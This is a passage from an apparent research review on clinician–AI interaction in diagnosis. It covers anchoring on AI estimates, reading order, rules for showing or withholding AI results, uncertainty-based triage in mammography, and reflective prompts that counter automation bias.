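Readers coped better with false marks. On a normal mammogram shown by AuntMinnie, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so when the AI displayed three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The marks may have slowed readers, but images with many marks may also be harder to read.

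Every reader in the study used the AI in the second session, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of a second reading. The readers had little experience with AI, and the AI was wrong far more often than in normal screening. No one saw the AI's marks after recording a reading, so the study identified a danger but didn't test this remedy.

In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while looking more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus* gives average reading times of 30.8 seconds with the AI and 29.4 without, which is not a significant difference. Narrowing the search is efficient when the AI marks the cancer, but it raises the risk that radiologists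 will overlook a cancer the AI has missed.

### How far the AI moves an estimate

An AI result's influence is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for DNA sequencing, and the study used 25% as the minimum. The experts first estimated alone, then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit per image.

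On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the reference standard with the AI. But in 67 of 560 readings, they moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, correcting an error in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Measuring only the average error would not have shown this.

In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. With roughly equal weights, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The experts abandoned correct answers no more often when they were rushed, but the resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points instead of 19.

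Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight experts gave the AI's estimates as anchoring, but giving equal weight to an independent second opinion is often sensible. People also rarely give the same estimate twice, which makes their first estimate seem to carry less weight than it did, and no group repeated the task without AI. The experts still moved their estimates towards the AI's when it was inaccurate, though less strongly, which is a clearer sign of a problem.

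### The pull of one's own first reading

Fogliato and colleagues ran an early radiology experiment on reading order, with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each image. For each finding, the AI gave a percentage and added a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start, and eight saw them only after entering provisional answers, which they could then change.

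| | AI from the start | AI after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that participants called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The rows for right and wrong AI results cover only findings that radiologists usually agree on, because the reference standard was a majority vote of other radiologists.

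Reading first made participants less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, equivalent to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. The AI alone reached 94%, so most of this resistance didn't help them. In the table, showing the AI first gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong, so showing it first is better overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is a rough estimate because the groups were small and the differences uncertain.

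The group that recorded a first reading before seeing the AI result and the group that saw it from the start both averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording a first reading took no measurable extra time. Those who saw the AI result from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, which suggests they took the disagreement more seriously. The order hardly affected findings that needed urgent care.

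Reading the images before seeing the AI result does not reliably protect against wrong advice. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, altered grades misled radiologists almost as often when shown after their own reading (33.9%) as before it (36.1%).

A 2026 randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also found no clear advantage in reading first. It compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, produced its own analysis, compared it with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis.

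| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for diagnostic reasoning | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 s | 688 s |

Physicians in the second group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, the time difference became statistically significant, at 92 seconds.

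These physicians were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI gave them specific criticisms, and they had to choose whether to keep or revise each answer. Anchoring on a first reading may therefore depend on what clinicians have to do on screen when they disagree with the AI.

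The trial also found that the AI could anchor on the physician's answers. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group and 3% of the time in the AI-first group. The model was instructed to ignore the physician's answers when generating its own diagnoses, but they still influenced it. Software should therefore produce and store the AI's answer before it receives the clinician's. A classifier that receives only the image avoids this problem, but a vision-language model that also reads the draft report may not.

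Neither order is clearly more accurate, so a designer can choose by task. Having the clinician read the image before seeing the AI result makes most sense when they have to search a large image for something small. There is less reason to do so when the lesion is already visible and only its diagnosis is uncertain, because the AI result has less search to influence. Reading first also leaves a record of the unaided diagnosis, which software needs to decide whether a disagreement is worth showing.

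### A rule for showing or withholding a result

Suppose a clinician has recorded a diagnosis and the AI disagrees. The software should show the AI's result if

*p* × *a* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *H* + *T*.

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is right in cases like this one. The clinician adopts a correct result with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. *G* is the benefit of correcting an error, *H* is the harm of replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and *T* is the value of the time she spends on the disagreement.

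In an invented screening example, the radiologist has decided not to recall a woman, but the AI has found a suspicious spot. The hospital values finding a cancer as much as avoiding 50 unnecessary recalls, so *G* is 50 and *H* is 1. Radiologists adopt 40% of the AI's correct results and 20% of its wrong ones. Checking the spot counts as 0.02 of an unnecessary recall.

| Chance that the spot is cancer | Expected gain | Expected harm plus time | Decision |
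|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.4 × 50 = 1.00 | 0.95 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.02 = 0.21 | Show |
| 2% | 0.02 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.40 | 0.98 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.02 = 0.22 | Show |
| 0.5% | 0.005 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.10 | 0.995 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.02 = 0.22 | Withhold |

The break-even point is about a 1.1% chance of cancer. The software should show the spot even when it is almost certainly harmless, because a missed cancer does much more harm than a recall.

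With the same values, the software should instead withhold the AI result when the radiologist wants to recall a woman and the AI has found nothing. Following the AI's advice would spare her an unnecessary recall if it is correct but miss a cancer if it is wrong. If 5% of such women have cancer, the AI is right for the other 95%. The expected gain from showing its result is still only 0.95 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.38, which is less than the expected harm plus time, 0.05 × 0.2 × 50 + 0.02 = 0.52.

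The rule adapts the value-based approach in *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024). The original version has a single acceptance rate, which depends on how confident the clinician and the AI are. If clinicians accept right and wrong advice equally often and the rule ignores their time, that rate cancels out. When the rule accounts for their time, advice they will probably reject becomes less worth showing.

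Tests of the approach used simulated decision-makers and data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one version of the heart disease task, the simulated expert was right 83% of the time and the AI 78%. An AI that always gave its advice made the results worse, even when the expert's time was not counted. Even an AI more accurate than the expert could do net harm once each disagreement carried a penalty. The selective version avoided these losses. But the simulated experts accepted advice according to a known formula, and real clinicians may be less predictable.

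A hospital would have to estimate *p*, *a* and *b* from its own cases, and the estimates would be rough for rare types of disagreement. It would also have to state how many unnecessary recalls it would accept to detect one more cancer, a number that any threshold for AI marks already implies.

### Adapting the display to who is more likely to be right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tested a simpler kind of selection on members of the public, who judged from five facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The software estimated each participant's chance of being right in four steps:

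1. The participant judged 20 people without AI.
2. The software inferred the rules that the participant seemed to be using, such as "older and well educated means a high income".
3. The participant corrected those rules.
4. For each new case, the software applied the rules to ten similar cases with known answers and counted how often they worked, giving closer matches more weight.

The software then compared this estimate with the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 70% of the cases, and 289 participants each used one of five displays:

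| Display | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| AI first if it was likelier to be right, otherwise the participant first | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden if the participant was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The last three displays all produced complementarity. Only the adaptive order significantly outperformed the display of the AI's confidence (p = 0.027), while the other two fell just short of significance (p = 0.078).

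When the participant was more likely to be right but the AI was also right, people did worse if the software hid the AI's answer than if they could see it. Those who often saw no answer also did worse than the confidence group when the AI was right but not very confident. Ma and colleagues suggest that they had got used to working without the AI. Changing the order is safer than hiding the answer because it keeps the AI's correct advice available.

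A clinician's judgement of a skin lesion is much harder to describe with rules than a guess based on age and education. A hospital could instead use her past accuracy on similar images, but few clinicians have enough scored readings of each type of lesion.

### Leaving uncertain cases to radiologists

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch screening simulation in which the AI gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. If the AI was certain, its decision on whether to recall the woman was final. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram in the usual way, without seeing the AI result.

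The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test the strategy. The AI was certain on 38% of the examinations.

| | Two radiologists for every case | AI for certain cases, two radiologists for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Readings by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |

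The AI was more accurate when it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96 on those cases and 0.87 on the others. It would have missed one cancer that the original screening had found, which was at an early stage and visible as calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. The two radiologists who first read her mammogram had disagreed about it.

The strategy resembles the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays, which assigned few cases to a radiologist working with the AI. The strategy reduces the number of readings, but could reduce reading hours proportionally less if uncertain cases take longer to read. The simulation also reused decisions from radiologists who had read every kind of case, and radiologists who receive only uncertain cases might read differently. The AI alone would have made about 19% of the recalls, while most women prefer at least one radiologist to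 read their mammogram.

### What clinicians may infer from silence

Any system that shows some results and not others also influences clinicians when it shows nothing. In Fogliato's experiment, participants could see the AI's percentage for every finding, but a red triangle appeared only from 60% upwards. These are the shares of findings that they called present on either side of that line:

| AI's percentage | AI from the start | AI after a first reading |
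|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, red triangle | 48% | 40% |

The jump at the line was much larger for those who saw the AI result from the start, although the AI's confidence in the findings was almost the same on both sides. They seem to have taken the missing triangle to mean the finding was absent, though the difference between 20% and 25% could be due to chance.

Radiologists can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing mark. In the invented screening table, 20 of the 9,500 women below the threshold had cancer, or about 2 per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 overall. But radiologists may then search less and miss the same cancers as the AI. Hall advises them to keep doing a full search and never to treat a missing mark on its own as a negative result.

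An unmarked image means something different when the software withholds results because the AI is uncertain. In the Dutch data, there were 8.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations among the uncertain cases and 9.8 among the certain ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who had learned to find unmarked images reassuring would be wrongly reassured by one of these.

Value-based selection creates another ambiguity, because the clinician sees nothing both when the AI agrees with her and when the software withholds a disagreement. In the ten datasets from the second section, the AI and the human agreed on about 66 of every 100 cases. If the software withheld 14 of the 34 disagreements, the clinician would see nothing in 80 cases. She might take all 80 as agreement and become more confident, although the AI had disagreed with her in 14 of them.

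The screen should therefore give the reason for an empty result:

| Message | What the clinician can infer |
|---|---|
| "AI found nothing above its threshold" | Disease is less likely than average, but the AI may have missed it |
| "AI too uncertain to report" | Almost nothing about whether the patient has the disease |
| "AI result withheld by selection rule" | The AI may have disagreed with her |
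| "AI did not run" | Nothing |

If the third message appears only when the AI disagrees with the clinician, it reveals the disagreement it was meant to hide. The software could show the same message when the two agree, but the clinician would then lose the benefit of a confirming opinion. Changing the order avoids this problem because every result eventually appears.

Another option is to show every result and add a warning to the unreliable ones. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes mammography software that does this, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. The software had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of women with a negative result had no cancer. In ordinary screening, more than 94.6% of all women have no cancer, so the test cases must have included far more cancers than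 usual. The negative predictive value therefore doesn't show how much a negative result should reassure a radiologist in ordinary screening.

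## Writing prompts that make the clinician reconsider

A clinician can glance at an AI result and carry on, no matter when it appears. A reflective prompt makes her respond to it, for example by naming a finding that doesn't fit her diagnosis. Researchers in medical education were testing similar prompts, with mixed results, before diagnostic AI was common in hospitals.

### Reflection without AI

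Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, worked on a procedure called deliberate reflection. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe its steps:

1. The physician reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis.
2. She lists the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings she would expect to see but that are missing.
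3. She names two alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.
4. She ranks the diagnoses by likelihood and chooses one.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, two reviews found that prompting clinicians to reconsider a diagnosis is among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. It helps most when a case is complex or when something misleads the physician, such as a recent patient with similar symptoms but a different disease.

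*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested deliberate reflection in diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, without AI. Sixty-one final-year medical students had 30 seconds to diagnose the condition in each of 12 photographs and rate their confidence. They then spent three and a half minutes either reflecting on the image or doing a crossword, and gave a final answer.

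| | Crossword | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 40.5% | 46.0% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Final confidence | 58.9% | 64.3% |

The reflection group finished 11.3 points ahead, but it was already 5.5 points ahead before anyone reflected. Its lead grew by about 5.9 points, or 0.7 of an image per student, after 42 minutes of reflection. The researchers assigned whole classes, not individual students, to each condition, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

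Reflection did not clearly improve calibration. On the harder half of the images, both groups' confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. The students corrected some diagnoses but did not learn to recognize which of their remaining answers were likely to be wrong.

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, however, neither a short nor a long guided reflection procedure made students more accurate than those who diagnosed from first impressions alone. The researchers suggest that novices already reason step by step, so their "first impression" may have included much of the reflection the procedure was meant to add.

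Training does not seem to turn the procedure into a habit. Kuhn and colleagues had general practice residents study worked examples and then explain the procedure on video to an imaginary colleague. One to three weeks later, the residents diagnosed new cases while thinking aloud, and they did not use the procedure unprompted. A hospital that wants clinicians to reflect on a case will probably have to prompt them while they are working on it.

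### Slowing down and checklists

Simply telling doctors to think harder does little to improve their accuracy. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to 204 Canadian residents. They told one year's volunteers to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the next year's to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case and the quick group took 69, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* lists further experiments with the same outcome, including a randomised trial with cases designed to mislead.

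Checklists have a better but uneven record. Of the four checklist studies in the review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, two found better accuracy in cardiology and one found no difference from usual care. The fourth concluded that a checklist could prevent errors in emergency departments by adding diagnoses for doctors to consider.

A checklist can also consist of questions, as in TWED (threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors), which *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes. It prompts the doctor to check whether they have considered other diagnoses, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether something about them or the situation might be distorting their judgement.

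*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) is a meta-analysis of 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. After three studies that included training were removed, the tools improved accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which means a typical doctor using a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one. The meta-analysis did not identify any feature that made some tools work better than others, so designers have little evidence for how to word a prompt.

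In the eye-tracking experiment reported in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents received suggested diagnoses, some of them wrong. Those who overturned a wrong suggestion had spent longer looking at the findings relevant to the correct diagnosis. The time they spent on findings relevant to the wrong diagnosis was not clearly related to whether they overturned it. Asking "What here would fit something else?" may therefore work better than asking clinicians to recheck the evidence for the suggested diagnosis. However, residents who already suspected the correct diagnosis would also have looked longer at the evidence for it.

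### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this kind of intervention to AI advice. They use the term "cognitive forcing function" for anything that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision and makes a person think analytically.

Their 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. Each saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, and it explained its suggested replacements. The researchers tested three forcing designs:

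- The participant had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- The participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- The participant waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure, or worked without AI.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
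|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Total accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the averages imply that participants found the right ingredient in about 72% of the meals it got right without forcing and 67% with it. That 5-point loss almost cancelled out the 19-point gain on the AI's errors because it applied to three times as many meals.

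Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the other kind, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. On average, they did not trust or like either kind significantly more, but people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose a prompt based on clinicians' preferences could end up with the least effective one.

The benefit also depended on the user's need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance. The gap is less worrying for the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, where both groups improved by 17 to 21 points.

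None of the three designs asked participants a question. The experiment is evidence about delaying advice or requiring a first answer, but it doesn't show what a well-written question would add.

### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) did test questions, again on members of the public. Participants predicted from a short profile whether someone had a high income. In one experiment, 241 people worked without AI, using either one of three methods meant to improve their calibration or no method.

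| Method | What participants did | Calibration | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the opposite | Named features that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Improved | More mentally demanding |
| Bet | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer, convertible into a small bonus | No clear change | Needs a real incentive |
| Feedback | Judged 20 practice cases, and saw after each one whether they had been too confident or not confident enough | Improved | Needs extra time and cases with known answers |

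All three methods raised accuracy. Participants who used none of them were the worst calibrated. They still rated their confidence as more appropriate than those who considered the opposite or received feedback did, so people can't reliably report whether they need such help.

A follow-up experiment tested feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half of the 117 new participants went through the feedback session first. They were less likely than the others to under-rely on the AI, but just as likely to follow it when it was wrong.

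When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident. This is sensible if both are well calibrated, but it also led them to make more errors than the other group when the AI was confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one.

The feedback group ended up more accurate than the AI alone, but the AI may have contributed little. These participants were already right 78% of the time before they saw its advice, and their final accuracy was not significantly higher. They had also practised on 20 extra cases with answers, so some of their lead may have come from learning the task.

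Feedback is still the easiest of the three methods to use in a hospital, where betting on patients' diagnoses would be hard to defend. An evaluator who has measured clinicians' calibration already has their probabilities and the reference standard, and can show each clinician her own calibration plot without adding time to later cases.

### Questions built from the patient's data

Clinicians soon start to ignore a fixed question such as "Could you be wrong?" Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues propose questions that use the patient's details and the AI's behaviour (*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, 2026). They started with a taxonomy of ten things a question can address, including the AI's decision boundaries ("Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were 5 years older?"), the user's assumptions, and the relevance of a particular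 piece of data.

They built a prototype for choosing treatment for chronic low back pain, based on software already in clinical use. It shows the predicted success of three treatments, together with questions such as these:

- Is the patient's age of 47 relevant, given that it is close to a warning threshold of 50?
- When did the patient have previous surgery, and where on the spine?
- Does the prediction change your first judgement, and if so, why?
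- Could the patient's expectation of recovery change from "no" to "yes"? That would raise the predicted success of surgery from 23% to 46%.

The software produces the last question by trying different combinations of patient details and looking for the smallest change that has the largest effect on the prediction.

In interviews, six spine specialists generally did not expect the questions to help them much, because the questions covered things they already checked or considered unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for teaching novices how the software works. For example, the software treats previous surgery as a reason against a new operation, but a clinician may be able to ignore surgery from 20 years ago.

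Fischer and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a question should fit the case, cover something outside the clinician's routine, have an answer she can give and act on, come at the right time, and not demand too much. These are opinions from six people who looked at a prototype, so nobody yet knows whether questions with those qualities improve decisions.

The researchers are also testing a way to generate questions automatically. A method called LIME estimates how much each patient detail raised or lowered the prediction. They then give the prediction and those details to a language model and instruct it to ask why the clinician would choose this treatment despite the points against it. Some of the resulting questions mentioned details that weren't in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician might waste time looking for these details or, worse, assume that the software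 had used them.

Prompts are also harder to write for images, because an image classifier works with pixels rather than named details such as age, which the back-pain software uses. A question about an X-ray would need either a system that can name findings reliably or fixed wording that leaves the naming to the radiologist.

Fischer and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure how people decide as well as whether they are right. They propose a questionnaire on cognitive engagement, with items such as whether the system helped the user compare options, but they have not yet validated it or used it with the prototype. The answers could be misleading, because a clinician may feel engaged without having considered anything new. In the income experiment, the worst-calibrated participants felt best about their confidence.

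### Competing diagnoses and skimmed answers

Some designers build the challenge into the advice itself, using "frictional" AI that is meant to make the user work to reach a decision. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) presents a version in which the clinician sees two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and has to decide between them like a judge. Either a single system offers both diagnoses, or two systems each defend one.

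Their experiment uses ten written cases and simulated advice. It measures accuracy, confidence and sense of agency, meaning whether participants felt steered, felt the decision was their own, and felt responsible for it. They described the design before they had results. Every participant sees the single recommendation before the competing diagnoses, so any improvement with the competing diagnoses could come from practice.

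Presenting arguments for two rival diagnoses has a plausible advantage over giving a single explanation. In the Korean chest-imaging experiment, better reasons made readers more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and a good argument for the rival diagnosis might offset that. But if both diagnoses are wrong, the format still implies that one of them is right.

Clinicians may not read the arguments. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 American clinicians use a language model on written cases about transplant patients with severe infections. In 86% of encounters, the clinicians used it to look up facts such as drug doses. They skimmed the answer in 70% of encounters, often stopping once they found the number they wanted. One said there were "maybe just a couple words that are kind of helpful".

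The clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers changed the task. Five of them had to write a note to a specialist, as they would for a real referral, and then give it to the AI. Diagrams of the AI's reasoning also drew more criticism and comparison than paragraphs of text did. With so few participants, these findings are only suggestions for a designer. A prompt may work better as part of something the radiologist already writes, such as the report, than as a separate block of text.

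### Three prompts for one chest X-ray

None of these experiments had clinicians answer a reflective question while reading images with an AI. The closest was the eye-tracking experiment on fluid around the lungs. Giving participants a card listing signs to look for made them check more, but it did not clearly improve their decisions. The three prompts below are therefore proposals for testing.

In an invented case, a 66-year-old man has a cough and a mild fever. The radiologist sees a white area in his right upper lung and records an 80% probability of pneumonia. The AI then gives a 60% chance of a tumour, 30% of pneumonia and 10% of something else.

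| Prompt | Wording | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | "Name one finding that does not fit pneumonia, and one you would expect with pneumonia but cannot see." | Keeping a wrong diagnosis after looking only for support |
| Second candidate | "If this is not pneumonia, what is it most likely to be? What would tell the two apart?" | Stopping at the first plausible diagnosis |
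| Confidence before and after | Before the AI result: "How likely is pneumonia?" Afterwards: "How likely is it now, and what on the image changed your mind?" | Becoming surer, or switching, only because of the AI |

The first prompt uses two of the lists from deliberate reflection. The radiologist might notice that the white area has an irregular, spiky edge, and that she can't see the dark, air-filled airways often visible in pneumonia. If she is about to switch to the AI's answer instead, the software should display the same question about a tumour. A prompt about only her own diagnosis would push her towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

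The second prompt can help even if she keeps her diagnosis. She might answer that a repeat X-ray after treatment would distinguish pneumonia from a tumour, because pneumonia usually clears and a tumour doesn't. Recommending that X-ray in the report protects the patient if the diagnosis is wrong. Unlike a display of disagreement, this prompt can also catch mistakes that she and the AI share.

The clinician should name the second candidate diagnosis herself before the software suggests one. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an experiment on treatment decisions, 12 of 19 clinicians considered giving a patient diuretics when the AI mentioned them, regardless of what else it showed about the drug, compared with one of six who saw no AI. A mention helps when a clinician has overlooked the right option, but a wrong candidate would probably get her attention just as easily. She can't name a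 disease she hasn't thought of, though, so the software could add the AI's candidate after she has answered.

The third prompt uses the radiologist's first reading, which some workflows already record. If her confidence drops from 80% to 45% and she cites the irregular edge, she has used the AI's result to find evidence, but if she cites only the AI's result, she has not checked it. The prompt is just as useful when the radiologist and the AI agree. The mammography residents described earlier often became more confident without finding anything new, and a question about the image would at least reveal this.

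### How much extra scepticism is worth

A prompt that makes clinicians doubt the AI's wrong results will probably also make them doubt some correct ones. On average across the ten datasets in the second section, only the AI was right in 21 of every 100 cases and only the person in 13, so a prompt that led clinicians to overrule the AI equally often in both kinds of case would lower their accuracy.

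Suppose a prompt lowers the uptake of correct opposing advice by *u* percentage points and raises the rejection of wrong opposing advice by *v* points. The number of right answers per 100 cases then changes by

(13 × *v* − 21 × *u*) / 100.

The two effects balance when *v* = (21 / 13) × *u*, so it takes about 1.6 points of extra rejection to offset each point of correct uptake lost.

| Uptake of correct advice | Rejection of wrong advice | Change in right answers per 100 cases |
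|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 5 points higher | −0.4 |
| 5 points lower | 8 points higher | 0.0 |
| 5 points lower | 15 points higher | +0.9 |
| 5 points higher | unchanged | +1.1 |
| 5 points higher | 5 points higher | +1.7 |

Prompts that encourage scepticism also have limited room to help. People already rejected 80% of the wrong advice, so even a perfect prompt could raise that rate by only 20 points, adding 2.6 right answers per 100 cases. A fall in uptake of correct advice from 34% to about 22% would cancel that gain. Raising uptake of correct advice to 100%, by contrast, would add 13.9 right answers per 100 cases.

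The ratio depends on the clinicians and the AI. Among the 223 dermatologists in the second section, only the AI was right in 1,384 readings and only the dermatologist was right in 569. A prompt would therefore have to increase rejection of wrong AI advice by 2.4 points to offset each point of lost uptake of correct advice. Where the AI is wrong in most disagreements, the ratio drops below 1 and a sceptical prompt becomes much more attractive.

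A hospital should also weight the two kinds of error by the harm they do. Suppose every correct opposing result identifies a tumour that the clinician missed, every wrong one leads to an unnecessary scan, and a missed tumour is five times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. The ratio then rises from 1.6 to about 8.

### When the software should prompt

Prompting on every case wastes time on easy ones. The same averages show how many prompts each trigger would produce, and how many of the answers it questions would otherwise end up wrong:

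| The software prompts when | Prompts per 100 cases | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician gives any answer | 100 | 26.5 |
| The clinician and the AI agreed from the start | 66 | 10 |
| The clinician keeps her own answer against the AI's | 24 | 14 |
| The clinician switches to the AI's answer | 10 | 3 |

Much of the research on cognitive forcing aims to stop people from switching to a wrong answer. In these averages, a prompt is more useful when the clinician keeps her own answer, because 57% of the answers she keeps are wrong, compared with 27% of the answers she switches to. She is right to keep her answer in 10 of the 24 cases that trigger a prompt, so the wording has to leave her free to do so.

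If the prompt led her to correct one in ten of the 14 wrong answers and abandon one in twenty of the 10 right ones, she would gain about 0.9 right answers per 100 cases. That is a small benefit, but at 20 seconds each, the 24 prompts would take only about eight minutes.

A hospital can narrow the trigger further by using the AI's calibrated confidence. If the AI is right in most disagreements where it gives a probability above 90%, a clinician who keeps her own diagnosis in those cases should explain why. A prompt triggered by disagreement would still miss the ten cases in which both are wrong. The software could also ask for a second possible diagnosis in a small random sample of cases where the clinician and the AI agree, or in all such cases where missing a disease would be especially dangerous.

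*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason through a problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. A prompt could therefore have the least effect on the cases a clinician finds hardest, whatever triggers it.

### Repetition and time

Clinicians will probably give the twentieth prompt of the day less thought than the first. De Jong compares this to warning fatigue, in which people automatically dismiss familiar alerts. A radiologist could learn to type "none" in the evidence box without looking at the X-ray again. Software can record how long she takes to answer and how often she repeats an answer, and the hospital can drop a prompt that no longer gets real answers.

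De Jong also raises the opposite worry, that the prompt could work so well that clinicians reflect only when the software prompts them. If the hospital then changed its software, they would lose the prompt and no longer have the habit of reflecting on their own. Experienced clinicians may also see constant questions as a sign that the hospital doubts their competence.

The time a prompt takes can decide whether it stays in use. Spending three and a half minutes on full deliberate reflection for each of those 24 cases would add 84 minutes per 100 cases. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that independent checks and delayed results use up the time that AI was supposed to save, which makes it harder to justify buying the system when radiologists are already accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution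 Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. De Jong expects hospitals to be tempted by rival products that offer the same advice without the questions.

Almost nothing is known about whether the benefits last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the income experiments about 20, and de Jong notes that most other research on AI-assisted decisions also used single sessions. For breast imaging, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says there is limited direct evidence even on the biases that prompts are meant to correct, and labels some of them theoretical.

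Clinicians' behaviour can change a great deal over that longer period. In the hospital system that *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's flags for blood clots in the lung, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

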